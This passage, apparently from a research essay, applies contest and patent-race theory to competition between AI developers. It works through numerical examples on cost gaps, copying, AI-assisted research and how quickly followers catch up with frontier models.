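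Only the difference form allows a side to spend nothing in equilibrium. In Tullock's contest, if neither side spent anything, either could turn an even chance into a certain win with a trivial outlay. In the difference form, if k = 0.04 and the prize is 100, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth what the unit costs, and further units add less. Both sides therefore spend nothing and expect 50 each. One side can also spend nothing while the other competes. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 and wins 93 per cent of the time, while the second spends nothing and keeps a 7 per cent chance. An AI developer that stops chasing the frontier but keeps some of its customers resembles the second side.

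The all-pay auction is the other extreme, equivalent to Tullock's contest with an infinitely large r. Everyone pays, and the highest effort wins outright. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists research races among its uses. A rival could beat any predictable bid by a penny, so bidders choose their amounts at random. With a prize of 100 and two bidders with equal costs, each is equally likely to choose any amount from 0 to 100. Each spends 50 on average and expects no profit.

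### Two developers with different costs

Suppose that r = 1, that the prize is worth V to both developers, and that a unit of effort costs the first c₁ and the second c₂. The first developer's expected profit is

V·x/(x + y) − c₁x.

It should increase x until one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs. Applying this rule to both developers gives

V·y/(x + y)² = c₁ and V·x/(x + y)² = c₂.

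Dividing the second equation by the first gives x/y = c₂/c₁, so the first developer wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Adding the equations shows that total effort, x + y, equals V/(c₁ + c₂). The first developer makes a share c₂/(c₁ + c₂) of this effort at a cost of c₁ per unit, so it spends

V·c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

The second developer spends the same amount, but the one with the lower unit cost gets more effort for the money.

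With V = 100 and equal costs, each developer spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If the second pays three times as much per unit, each spends 18.75 and the first wins 75 per cent of the time. The first expects a profit of 56.25 and the second 6.25.

If cancelling an advance means matching it unit for unit, the cost-exchange ratio R for the first developer's advances is c₁/c₂. The responder wins with probability R/(1 + R), and each side spends V·R/(1 + R)². This spending is highest when the two sides' costs are equal (R = 1). It falls as the costs diverge, whichever side has the lower cost, and is the same at R = 3 as at R = 1/3. At 2.5, the ratio in the earlier example of a three-month lead, each side would spend about 20 and the responder would win 71 per cent of the time.

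However, a cost gap between developers calms the race only in terms of money spent. A threefold gap can open because one developer's costs rise or because the other's fall, and these two changes have very different effects on effort.

| Unit costs | Each side spends | Effort of the cheaper side | Effort of the dearer side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
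| 1/2 and 3/2 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1/3 and 1 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 18.75 |

Spending drops by the same amount whether one side's costs triple or fall to a third. Both sides make less effort when the costs triple, but when they fall to a third, the side whose costs fell more than doubles its effort. A discovery that makes research cheaper for one company could therefore reduce what the two rivals spend and still speed up progress at the frontier.

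Economists often say that inequality discourages effort, because the weaker side gives up and the stronger side relaxes. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that this claim has no robust basis in the theory of one-off contests, because the result depends on how the inequality arises. The table is consistent with their argument. They also cite mixed evidence from sport, where a star's presence seems to lower the performance of others in golf and chess but raise it in sprinting and swimming.

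Total spending also rises with the number of competitors. If n developers have equal costs and r = 1, each spends V(n − 1)/n². For a prize of 100, two developers spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and five spend 16 each, or 80 in total.

### When extra effort is more decisive

With equal costs, each developer spends V·r/4 as long as r is no greater than 2. At r = 2, the two together spend the whole prize. If the formula still applied at r = 3, each would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, and would do better to stay out. Baye and colleagues show that for r above 2 the bidders randomise, and that their combined spending never exceeds the prize on average, because either can avoid an expected loss by spending nothing. In a single all-pay auction with equal costs, though, the two bids add up to more than the prize half the time. Real players may also depart from the theory. In an experiment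 with r = 1 that Baye and colleagues discuss, players spent 56 per cent of the prize instead of the predicted 50.

*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) brings together the results for unequal players at every exponent. Its players value the prize differently, but a player who pays three times as much per unit makes the same choices as one who values the prize a third as highly. With a prize of 100, the paper's formulas imply the following average spending.

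| Exponent r | Each side spends, equal costs | Each side spends, threefold gap | Cheaper side wins, threefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 63% |
| 1 | 25 | 18.75 | 75% |
| 1.25 | 31.25 | 20.2 | 80% |
| 2 or more | 50 | 16.7 | 83% |

A threefold cost gap cuts spending by 7 per cent at r = 0.5, by a quarter at r = 1 and by two-thirds at r = 2 or more. The gap therefore reduces spending more as the contest becomes more decisive. In the all-pay auction, the weaker developer stays out two-thirds of the time. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use the same kind of effect to explain why few groups lobby for a political favour and why they spend so little compared with its value.

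A small cost gap has much less effect. If one developer's costs are 10 per cent higher than the other's, each still spends about 45 in the all-pay auction. Developers with similar costs would therefore have an expensive race even though one had a clear advantage.

In an all-pay auction, the side with lower costs never needs to exceed V/c₂, the most effort its rival could make without spending more than the prize is worth. It picks its effort at random, with every level from zero to that amount equally likely, so its average effort is V/(2c₂), which does not depend on its own costs. Lowering those costs from 1 to 1/3 while the rival's stay at 1 leaves its average effort at 50, whereas at r = 1 the same change raised its effort from 25 to 56.25. Tripling the rival's costs reduces its average effort from 50 to 16.7. The effect of cheaper research on the pace at the frontier therefore depends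 on how close the race is to winner-takes-all.

### Sunk spending and the dollar auction

In these contests each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which bidders can see each other's bids and raise their own. An auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also pays and gets nothing. Amann and Leininger (1996) cite Shubik's work as an example of economists using models that resemble all-pay auctions.

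Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents, and one bidder has offered 90 cents and the other 95. The first bidder loses 90 cents by quitting but breaks even if it bids a dollar and its rival quits. Once it bids a dollar, the rival stands to lose 95 cents. The rival can cut this loss to 5 cents by bidding $1.05 if the first bidder then quits. At this point neither can make a profit, but both can still have a reason to bid.

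The earlier bid is a sunk cost, because the bidder has to pay it whether it quits or is outbid. Only the extra 10 cents matters for the next decision. Since 10 cents is a tenth of the prize, raising the bid is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of quitting. This holds whether the bids are near 50 cents or near $50.

If each bidder has exactly a 10 per cent chance of quitting at every turn, the other is indifferent between raising and quitting, so the two are in equilibrium. Once one of them raises, the two together spend another dollar on average, with a 12 per cent chance of spending more than two. The calculation assumes that neither runs out of money. A bidder that knows it will run out first has little reason to start.

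Money spent on training an AI model is partly sunk, like bids in the dollar auction. A developer that has already spent 200 pursuing a prize of 100 may still be right to spend 10 more for a one-in-five chance of winning it, even though the whole project will lose money. But developers, unlike those bidders, may earn revenue along the way. A developer that quits may also be able to sell its chips or keep offering its existing models, and the more it can recover by leaving, the less pressure it faces to continue.

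### When both sides spend more

In Tullock's contest, doubling both sides' efforts leaves the odds unchanged. By contrast, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies conflicts in which growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. One of its models deals with zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found but the software's defenders have not.

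Suppose that a program has N flaws and that each unit of effort finds one of them. The defender finds D flaws and fixes them, leaving a fraction (N − D)/N. The attacker finds A flaws independently of the defender, so the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N,

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight and none if each finds all ten. At low levels of effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to exploit. At high levels the defender has fixed most of what the attacker finds.

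The relative effort an attack requires also changes. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort when the defender puts in 1, 2 units when the defender puts in 5, and 10 when the defender puts in 9. The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's therefore falls from 1.1 to 0.4 and then returns to 1.1. A cost ratio measured at one level of spending can be badly wrong at another, even if the technology and the price of effort stay the same.

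Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in a model of ground invasion. A small defending army has to spread itself thinly along the border while the attacker concentrates on a few points, but a large defending army can hold the whole border strongly.

The same pattern does not appear in their model of missile defence. If each missile faces one interceptor with an even chance of hitting it, half the missiles get through on average, whether there are ten or a hundred. The defender could avoid this only by filling every possible path with interceptors, which would probably get in one another's way.

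The flaw-finding model assumes that the two sides search independently and that no new flaws appear. If both sides use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, the defender benefits. But new code brings new flaws, and the defender gains a lasting advantage only if it finds them faster than programmers introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

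The formula could also describe research, with N as the number of useful ideas waiting to be found. It would then give the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. Larger budgets on both sides would first widen the leader's advantage and then shrink it as ideas ran out. If each discovery opens up new ideas, the advantage need not shrink. AI research so far seems closer to the second case, although nobody can count the ideas that remain.

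### Why balance can be the worst case

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that welfare first falls and then rises as the advantage of attack grows. Many other scholars hold that countries are worse off when attack is easier than defence. In the paper's model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner never has to arm again.

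Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, each state needs more arms to deter the other. Eventually deterrence fails, and the wars that follow are long and destructive when attack and defence are evenly matched. If attack becomes easier still, welfare rises again, though not necessarily to its original level. Wars then end sooner, and states spend less preparing for them, because attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army.

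In the simplest version of the model, a war can be better than an expensive peace. Each state has an income of 1 a year, spends a of it on arms, and values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The states share disputed assets that yield 0.2 a year. The winner of a war gets all of these assets, gains another 0.5 a year from the loser's territory after the first year, and pays war costs of 0.2 a year. Peace is worth (1 − a + 0.1)/0.1 to each state, and a war with even odds is worth 1 − a + 0.5 × 13.5, where 13.5 is the present value of victory. If arms take a tenth of income, peace is worth 10 and war 7.65, but if they take half, peace is worth 6 and war 7.25.

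Bressler and colleagues cite late sixteenth-century Japan, where new weapons and military organisation allowed three successive leaders to unify the country after more than a century of civil war. They also warn that governments have often overestimated the power of attack. Austria-Hungary in 1914 and Germany in 1941, for example, expected quick victories but ended up fighting for years. Where federation is possible, it brings the gains of unification without a war.

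This result resembles the cost example, in which rivals with equal costs also spend the most. The improvement at the far end of the U is harder to apply to AI, because it depends on the loser disappearing and the winner no longer having to arm. If a follower can match each advance for 4 after the leader has paid 10, a quick win doesn't end the race. The model's measure of welfare also includes only the two states' payoffs. A decisive victory for one AI developer might save both companies money while leaving their customers, or everyone else, worse off.

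### A fixed prize and a single choice

All the contests so far take the prize as given. In Tullock's contest and the all-pay auction, doubling V doubles spending, so a developer's belief about the value of winning can matter as much as its costs. Hirshleifer noted that a fuller theory would also explain the prize's value. AI research can itself increase the prize by creating a larger market. Bos and Ranger (2013), in *All-Pay Auctions with Polynomial Rewards*, and Betto and Thomas (2024) study all-pay contests in which effort changes the prize.

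Suppose that in Tullock's contest r = 1, each unit of effort costs 1, and the prize starts at 100 but grows by 0.5 for every unit of effort that either developer adds. Each developer then spends 50, instead of the 25 they would spend if the prize were fixed at 100. The prize grows to 150, so each still expects a profit of 25. If every unit of effort instead reduced the prize by 1, perhaps because competition drove down prices, each would spend only 12.5 and again expect a profit of 25. We can therefore infer little about how profitable the race is from how much developers spend.

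The formulas also hold unit costs fixed. If the follower can copy the leader's discoveries cheaply, the leader's effort lowers the follower's unit cost, c₂. Suppose c₂ falls from three times the leader's unit cost to the same level. At r = 1, each side's spending then rises from 18.75 to 25, and the follower's chance of winning rises from 25 to 50 per cent. A leader that expected this would have less reason to make the first advance.

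A model in which developers choose their spending once, all at the same time, also leaves out what they learn during the race. A developer that finds itself far behind may stop spending, and one that is far ahead may slow down. Models with several stages allow for these changes.

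## How a lead changes the effort of leader and follower

In a patent race, companies spend on research and the first to make a discovery takes the prize. Economists have modeled such races since the late 1970s, and their models differ on what a company does when it gets ahead or falls behind. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about what a company can see and how far its past research counts. In the earliest models, no company can get ahead of another.

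### Races in which nobody can get ahead

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, gave each company a constant chance per unit of time of making the discovery. Suppose that a company spends x and succeeds at a rate h, that its rivals together succeed at a rate a, and that money loses value at a yearly rate i. If the company pays for all its research at the start, its expected profit from a prize V is

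V·h/(h + a + i) − x.

The i in the fraction accounts for the cost of waiting. Without it, the fraction would be the company's share of the total success rate, which is Tullock's formula with success rates in place of efforts.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, a reply to Loury under the same main title, made x a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. Apart from a fixed cost of entry, the expected profit becomes

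(V·h − x)/(h + a + i).

This small change reverses the effect of competition on each company's spending. In an example with a prize of 100, a discount rate of 10 per cent and a success rate of √x/10, where x is a company's spending, the company must quadruple its spending to double its success rate.

| | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Loury: each spends at the start | 12.3 | 7.6 |
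| Loury: average wait for the discovery | 17 months | 9 months |
| Lee and Wilde: each spends per year | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| Lee and Wilde: average wait for the discovery | 17 months | 5 months |

In Loury's model, a company pays the whole cost at the start and loses it even if a rival wins a month later, so having more rivals discourages it from spending. In Lee and Wilde's model, a company pays as it goes and stops when a rival wins. More rivals then make each company hurry, although its total spending falls from about 18 to 9 because the race is so much shorter. An AI developer that builds its own data centre is closer to Loury's case, and one that rents chips by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's. In both models, more competitors bring the discovery forward. Loury also found that each company spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores the loss its success causes to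 the others.

Neither model has a leader, because a company that has searched for five years is as likely to succeed next month as one that started yesterday.

### When a small lead ends the race

In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a company's success rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and neither of the two companies can work faster than the other. The prize is large enough to make the race profitable for one company but not for two that both continue to the end. If one company starts even a day earlier, the other quits at once.

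The follower quits because both companies can foresee that it would have to quit later. If both carried on, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit from staying to the end. From then on it would never leave, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to. The follower therefore has no reason to spend anything now, even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of winning might be almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε (epsilon) stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

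The result holds only if the prize is too small for both companies to profit by carrying on to the end. Otherwise, neither has to leave. Several AI developers have stayed near the frontier for years, which suggests either that the prize is large enough for more than one of them or that investors believe it is.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied a race without luck in which each side responds to the other's moves. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. In his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) explains that a company can be the effective leader even when it is further from the finish, if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. Merely wanting to stop its rival from winning also gives a company an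 advantage.

The chance to overtake the leader keeps the follower in the race. In a model by Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, each with an uncertain result. A company with less experience may be lucky and finish the first stage before the leader, whose best choice may then be to quit. The follower therefore competes as long as it has some hope of becoming the favourite, but a small chance of winning from behind is not enough to keep it competing.

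### A three-step race solved backwards

Leapfrogging is also possible without luck if companies learn of each other's progress with a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues analysed such a race, and a short version can be solved by working backward from the end.

Two developers race to complete three steps and win a prize of 100. In each period, a developer can rest at no cost, take one step for 5 or take two steps for 15. Each knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period but not what the rival is doing now. If both reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further past it wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

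Suppose first that both developers have one step left. Each takes two, because a developer that took only one would lose to a rival that took two. Each expects a payoff of 50 − 15 = 35.

Now suppose the leader has one step left and the follower two. If the leader hurries and takes two steps, it wins for certain and keeps 85. If it takes one step and the follower has given up, it keeps 95. But if the follower takes two steps against a leader taking one, they tie, and the leader expects 45 and the follower 35. The leader wants to go slowly when the follower gives up and hurry when the follower chases, while the follower wants to chase only a slow leader. Each could take advantage of a predictable rival, so both randomise.

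The follower is indifferent between chasing and giving up when the leader goes slowly 30 per cent of the time, because the expected gain from chasing, 0.3 × 50, equals its cost of 15. The leader is indifferent between going slowly and going fast when the follower chases 20 per cent of the time, because going slowly then yields 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85, the same as going fast. If the follower has three steps left, it gives up because it cannot finish in time.

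| Follower's steps left (leader has one) | Leader's average spending | Follower's average spending | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

Both developers spend the most when they are level, and both spend less as the gap widens. A single step is worth 50 to the leader.

One stage earlier, when the leader has two steps left and the follower has three, the leader hurries 57 per cent of the time and the follower chases only 8 per cent of the time. At the start, when each has three steps left, both hurry. They are then level with one step left, hurry again and expect 20 each. Together they spend 60 and finish in two periods. A single developer would spend 15 and take three periods, so competition saves one period at an extra cost of 45.

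A larger prize makes the race fiercer when the developers are level. Doubling it to 200 would let them sustain the fast pace from twelve steps out instead of six. When one is a step behind near the finish, doubling the prize in this example cuts how often the follower chases from 20 per cent of the time to 10, because the leader has so much to lose that even a small threat makes it hurry. This differs from the claim by Fudenberg and colleagues that a larger prize raises the follower's expected effort.

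The follower has a chance only because news of progress takes time to arrive. Halving that delay halves the largest gap at which the follower keeps trying, and if news arrives instantly, any lead ends the race.

### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a race in which progress is visible and depends partly on luck. Two companies must each complete two equally difficult stages, and each chooses how much to spend after seeing which stage the other has reached. Completing only the first stage earns nothing.

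Their equations can be solved for a prize of 100, a discount rate of 10 per cent, and a yearly cost of 50 times the square of the success rate. At this cost, a company's best success rate is its gain from the next breakthrough divided by 100.

| A company's position | Value of the position | Gain from the next breakthrough | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two stages left | 18 | 35 | 6.2 |
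| Ahead by a stage | 53 | 47 | 11.0 |
| Behind by a stage | 5 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Level, one stage left | 30 | 70 | 24.2 |

The leader's position is worth 53, so winning would add only 47. If the follower draws level, the leader's position falls to 30 and winning would add 70, so the former leader more than doubles its spending. The former follower also has more to gain, because its next success would win the prize rather than just bring it level. In this example, a company that falls behind has about a 17 per cent chance of winning in the end, because it must catch up before the leader finishes and then win an even contest.

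Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always spends more than the follower and that both speed up if the follower catches up. The effect of one company first pulling ahead is less certain. The leader has a reason to speed up because it is closer to the prize, but also a reason to slow down because its rival is less of a threat. In their simulations where the follower stayed in the race, the leader usually sped up and the follower never did. If each company also has to pay a fixed cost to stay in the race, the follower may quit, especially when that cost is high or the prize is small.

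Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found in a more general race that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort grows as the gap narrows. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort in laboratory races was highest when players were tied. But an earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, gave only limited support to the 1987 model.

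The theory has an important exception when knowledge does more than complete a stage, which is its only role in these races. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) made a company's success rate depend on both its current research and its accumulated knowledge. Suppose a leader's past work gives it a 30 per cent chance of success this year even if it spends nothing. It can ease off, whereas a follower without that knowledge has to rely on current spending. Doraszelski finds that the follower eventually works harder than the leader, and that total spending need not be highest when the two are level. Early in the race, the follower may still work less than the leader if knowledge becomes more productive as it builds up.

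Doraszelski gives examples of rivals that sped up when challenged. After Transmeta announced a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised a matching Pentium for the following year. The Human Genome Project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 after Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. These cases show that rivals sometimes answer an advance with more effort, but a few anecdotes can't establish how often. The earlier models could also explain such a response if the rival thought the gap was still small.

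### When the follower must catch up before overtaking

A patent race ends when somebody wins, but AI developers release one model and start on the next, so the leader keeps its position only until a rival matches it. In models of step-by-step innovation, a follower has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cite Aghion and colleagues (2001) for building this idea into a model of economic growth.

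A small example shows how free copying affects such a race. Two companies each earn 2 a year when they are level. If one moves a step ahead, it earns 10 a year and the other earns nothing. The leader cannot get more than one step ahead, so it does no research until the follower catches up. The follower can do so through its own research or by copying the leader for free, which happens at a rate of f per year. At f = 1, copying alone would take a year on average. Research at a rate of n steps a year costs 10n² a year, and the discount rate is again 10 per cent.

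A company that is level with its rival should then choose the n that satisfies

10n² + 20(0.1 + f)n = 8,

where 8 is the extra yearly profit from being ahead. A higher f makes the lead shorter and so lowers n. The follower's best research rate comes from a similar equation.

| Free copying rate, f | Research rate of each level company | Follower's own research rate | Average length of a lead | Steps at the frontier per year |
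|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 31 months | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 22 months | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 11 months | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 4 months | 0.23 |

When a follower can copy advances for free, both companies do less research, because a company trying to take the lead expects to hold it only briefly and the follower can wait. A little copying still speeds up the frontier, because the companies spend more time level and only level companies try to push it forward. When copying is very easy, so little of the reward is left that progress slows. A cost-exchange ratio that favours the follower can therefore speed up the frontier or slow it down.

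The example exaggerates the first effect because its leader rests while ahead. A real leader can try to extend its lead, and may do so just to stay ahead if it expects quick imitation. Copying would then raise the pace less, because the frontier would also keep moving while the leader was ahead.

Imitation can also be profitable for a company that never fully catches up. Doraszelski allows for this by giving the loser a smaller prize. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 40, they are competing for the difference of 60. In Tullock's contest with r = 1 and equal costs, each would then spend 15, instead of the 25 they would spend if the loser got nothing.

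Effort also depends on what companies earn when they are level. Vickers found that, in a sequence of patent races, fierce competition for customers can make one company increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead to frequent changes of leader. If level rivals cut prices until neither makes a profit, the follower gains little by catching up, while the leader has a great deal to lose if the follower does so. A price war between AI developers could therefore make the leader's position safer, if the leader can survive it.

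### Whether AI leads grow or shrink

In all these models, research turns into progress at a fixed rate. AI may change that rate during the race, because a better AI system can help build the next one. If the leader's research speeds up first, its lead might grow until nobody can catch up.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that even if AI improves gradually, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo was answering people who expected gradual progress spread over many projects, with ideas passing between them through trade and theft, and who thought it implausible that one project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He later added a note saying that his original argument had made a big mistake.

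That comparison with the rest of the world turns out to matter if a project keeps its ideas secret. Suppose that developers find new ideas in proportion to the ideas they can already use, and that together they would increase the common stock by 50 per cent a year. One developer, which does a share s of the world's research, stops publishing but still reads what the others publish. Its secret ideas eventually settle at

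s/(1 − 2s)

of the public stock. With a tenth of the world's research, hoarding gives the developer only 12.5 per cent more ideas than its rivals have, which they would find in about four months. With 40 per cent, it ends up with three times as many ideas as they have. At half or more, its advantage grows without limit. If its secrets leak or its rivals rediscover them, the advantage is smaller in every case.

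AI assistance could produce the same effect without secrecy about ideas, if the leader alone has the best assistant. The size of the resulting lead depends on whether it is measured in work or in calendar time. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and a new model makes research ten times faster. If both companies get the model on the same day, the follower can reach the leader's current position in 18 days. The amount of work between them is the same, but the lead in calendar time has shrunk by nine-tenths.

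If each company speeds up only when it builds such a model itself, the leader has six months of fast research before the follower begins. In that time it does what would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower stays six months behind on the calendar, but the difference between their systems is ten times as large. In cases between these two, the result depends on how long only the leader can use the model.

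| Months of exclusive use | Lead in months of work at the old pace | Lead in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 60 | 6 |

With three months of exclusive use, the lead becomes more than five times as large when measured in work, but shorter when measured in time. The difference in capability may matter more to a government worried about a rival's military power. A leader that wants to run safety tests without being overtaken can pause only for as long as its lead in time.

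Companies sell access to their models, so a follower may not need to build its own research assistant. The usual argument that AI-assisted research will widen leads depends on each company having to build its own. If a leader builds three generations of a model, each with the help of the last, a follower might skip the first two, buy access to the third and use it to build a fourth. If each generation costs 10, the leader has paid 30 and the follower only the price of access. The leader can start on the fourth generation at the same time, so the follower doesn't automatically get ahead, but much of the earlier lead has gone.

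A leader can try to stop rivals from using its model to build competing systems. It can ban such use, although the ban may be hard to enforce. It can also keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker or more specialised one. That gives up revenue, which a company with large computing bills may need, and it fails if somebody steals the model. Limiting how much each customer can use would give up less revenue, and it might be enough if automated research needs a great many copies of the model running at once.

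Access to the same assistant would not make the companies equal. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can't run as many experiments, and it may also lack data or methods that the assistant cannot reconstruct.

The predicted effect of a lead therefore depends mainly on how long the leader alone benefits from the faster research its AI model makes possible. If that benefit lasts for most of the time rivals need to build an equivalent, the leader's advantage in capability grows, and the race models in which developers can see each other's progress predict that followers will cut back or quit. If rivals get the same help within weeks and have enough chips to use it, they stay close to level with the leader, which is where most of those race models predict the greatest effort.

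## What it costs to catch up with a frontier AI model

How long a lead lasts depends partly on what it costs a rival to catch up. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes the first study to measure this cost, which he published with Schwartz and Wagner in 1981. For 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms, they compared what the innovator spent with what a legal imitation cost, from the first applied research to the start of production and marketing. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost of imitating the other 14.

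An imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original on average, a cost-exchange ratio of roughly 1.5, and took about 70 per cent as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as the original, so the ratio was above 2.5 or below 1.1. About one in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked and that no patent disclosed. Patents gave limited protection. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent (about 30 per cent for prescription drugs), and rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

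An AI developer can save money by following because chips and algorithms improve while it waits, ideas reach it through publications and staff, and it can train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). Distillation is a little like analysing a rival's drug to find out what is in it, which Mansfield says would often be quick and cheap without patents.

### How far behind the followers are

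How much a follower saves by waiting depends on how long after the leader it reaches the same level. Epoch AI measures this delay by comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with far less compute than the American leaders, so their delay is a reasonable guide to how long a follower takes to catch up.

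Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of model ability. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some abilities: six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

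A follower that takes four months to match a leader's model is still behind when it does, because the leader has kept improving. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026 on another index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60.

### What a follower saves by waiting

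Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor F every year. If the leader pays C, a follower that arrives m months later pays C divided by F^(m/12). The cost-exchange ratio from this cause alone is therefore

F^(m/12).

With F = 3 and a lag of four months, the ratio is the cube root of 3, or about 1.4. Doubling the lag squares the ratio.

Estimates of F run from about 3 to 60, largely because researchers measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three low ones. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price customers pay for a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. They attributed threefold of that to better algorithms and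 the rest to cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

The highest estimates of how fast the training compute needed to match a given level of ability falls come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with the dangers of AI. For each of a series of scores on a common index of model ability, the analysis finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to estimate how fast the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

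These results are shaky because the slopes for single scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and one odd model can change a slope a great deal. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The gap was large because xAI had used a lot of chips, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week.

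A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, were driving the result. Dropping both reduced the average from about 60 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The two ended up with fairly similar forecasts. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with a range of 2 to 200, and the critic's forecast implied about 13-fold.

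Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and puts the figure at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table shows the ratio each estimate implies.

| Yearly fall in cost, F | What the figure represents | Ratio at 3 months | Ratio at 4 months | Ratio at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Better algorithms, low estimate | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
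| 6 | Price of using a model, cheaper chips included | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess for training | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 16 | MIRI's median | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 60 | MIRI's weighted average | 2.8 | 3.9 | 10.9 |

The higher figures reflect more than waiting. MIRI's analysis counts models whose developers learned from the leader's success or trained on its outputs, so its 60-fold fall already includes some of the savings from spillovers and distillation. Multiplying 3.9 by a further saving from distillation would count some savings twice. For waiting alone, the ratio is probably nearer 1.4 or 1.8.

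The leader could have paid the follower's lower price by delaying its own training run four months, so its extra spending bought time. The follower faces the same choice every month. At F = 10, a follower that could catch up today for $1 billion saves about $175 million by waiting another month. It should wait only if matching the leader's present model a month sooner would earn it less than that.

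Waiting saves little for companies that release models within days of each other. At a lag of ten days, the ratio is 1.03 for F = 3 and 1.12 for F = 60.

### What publications and staff pass on

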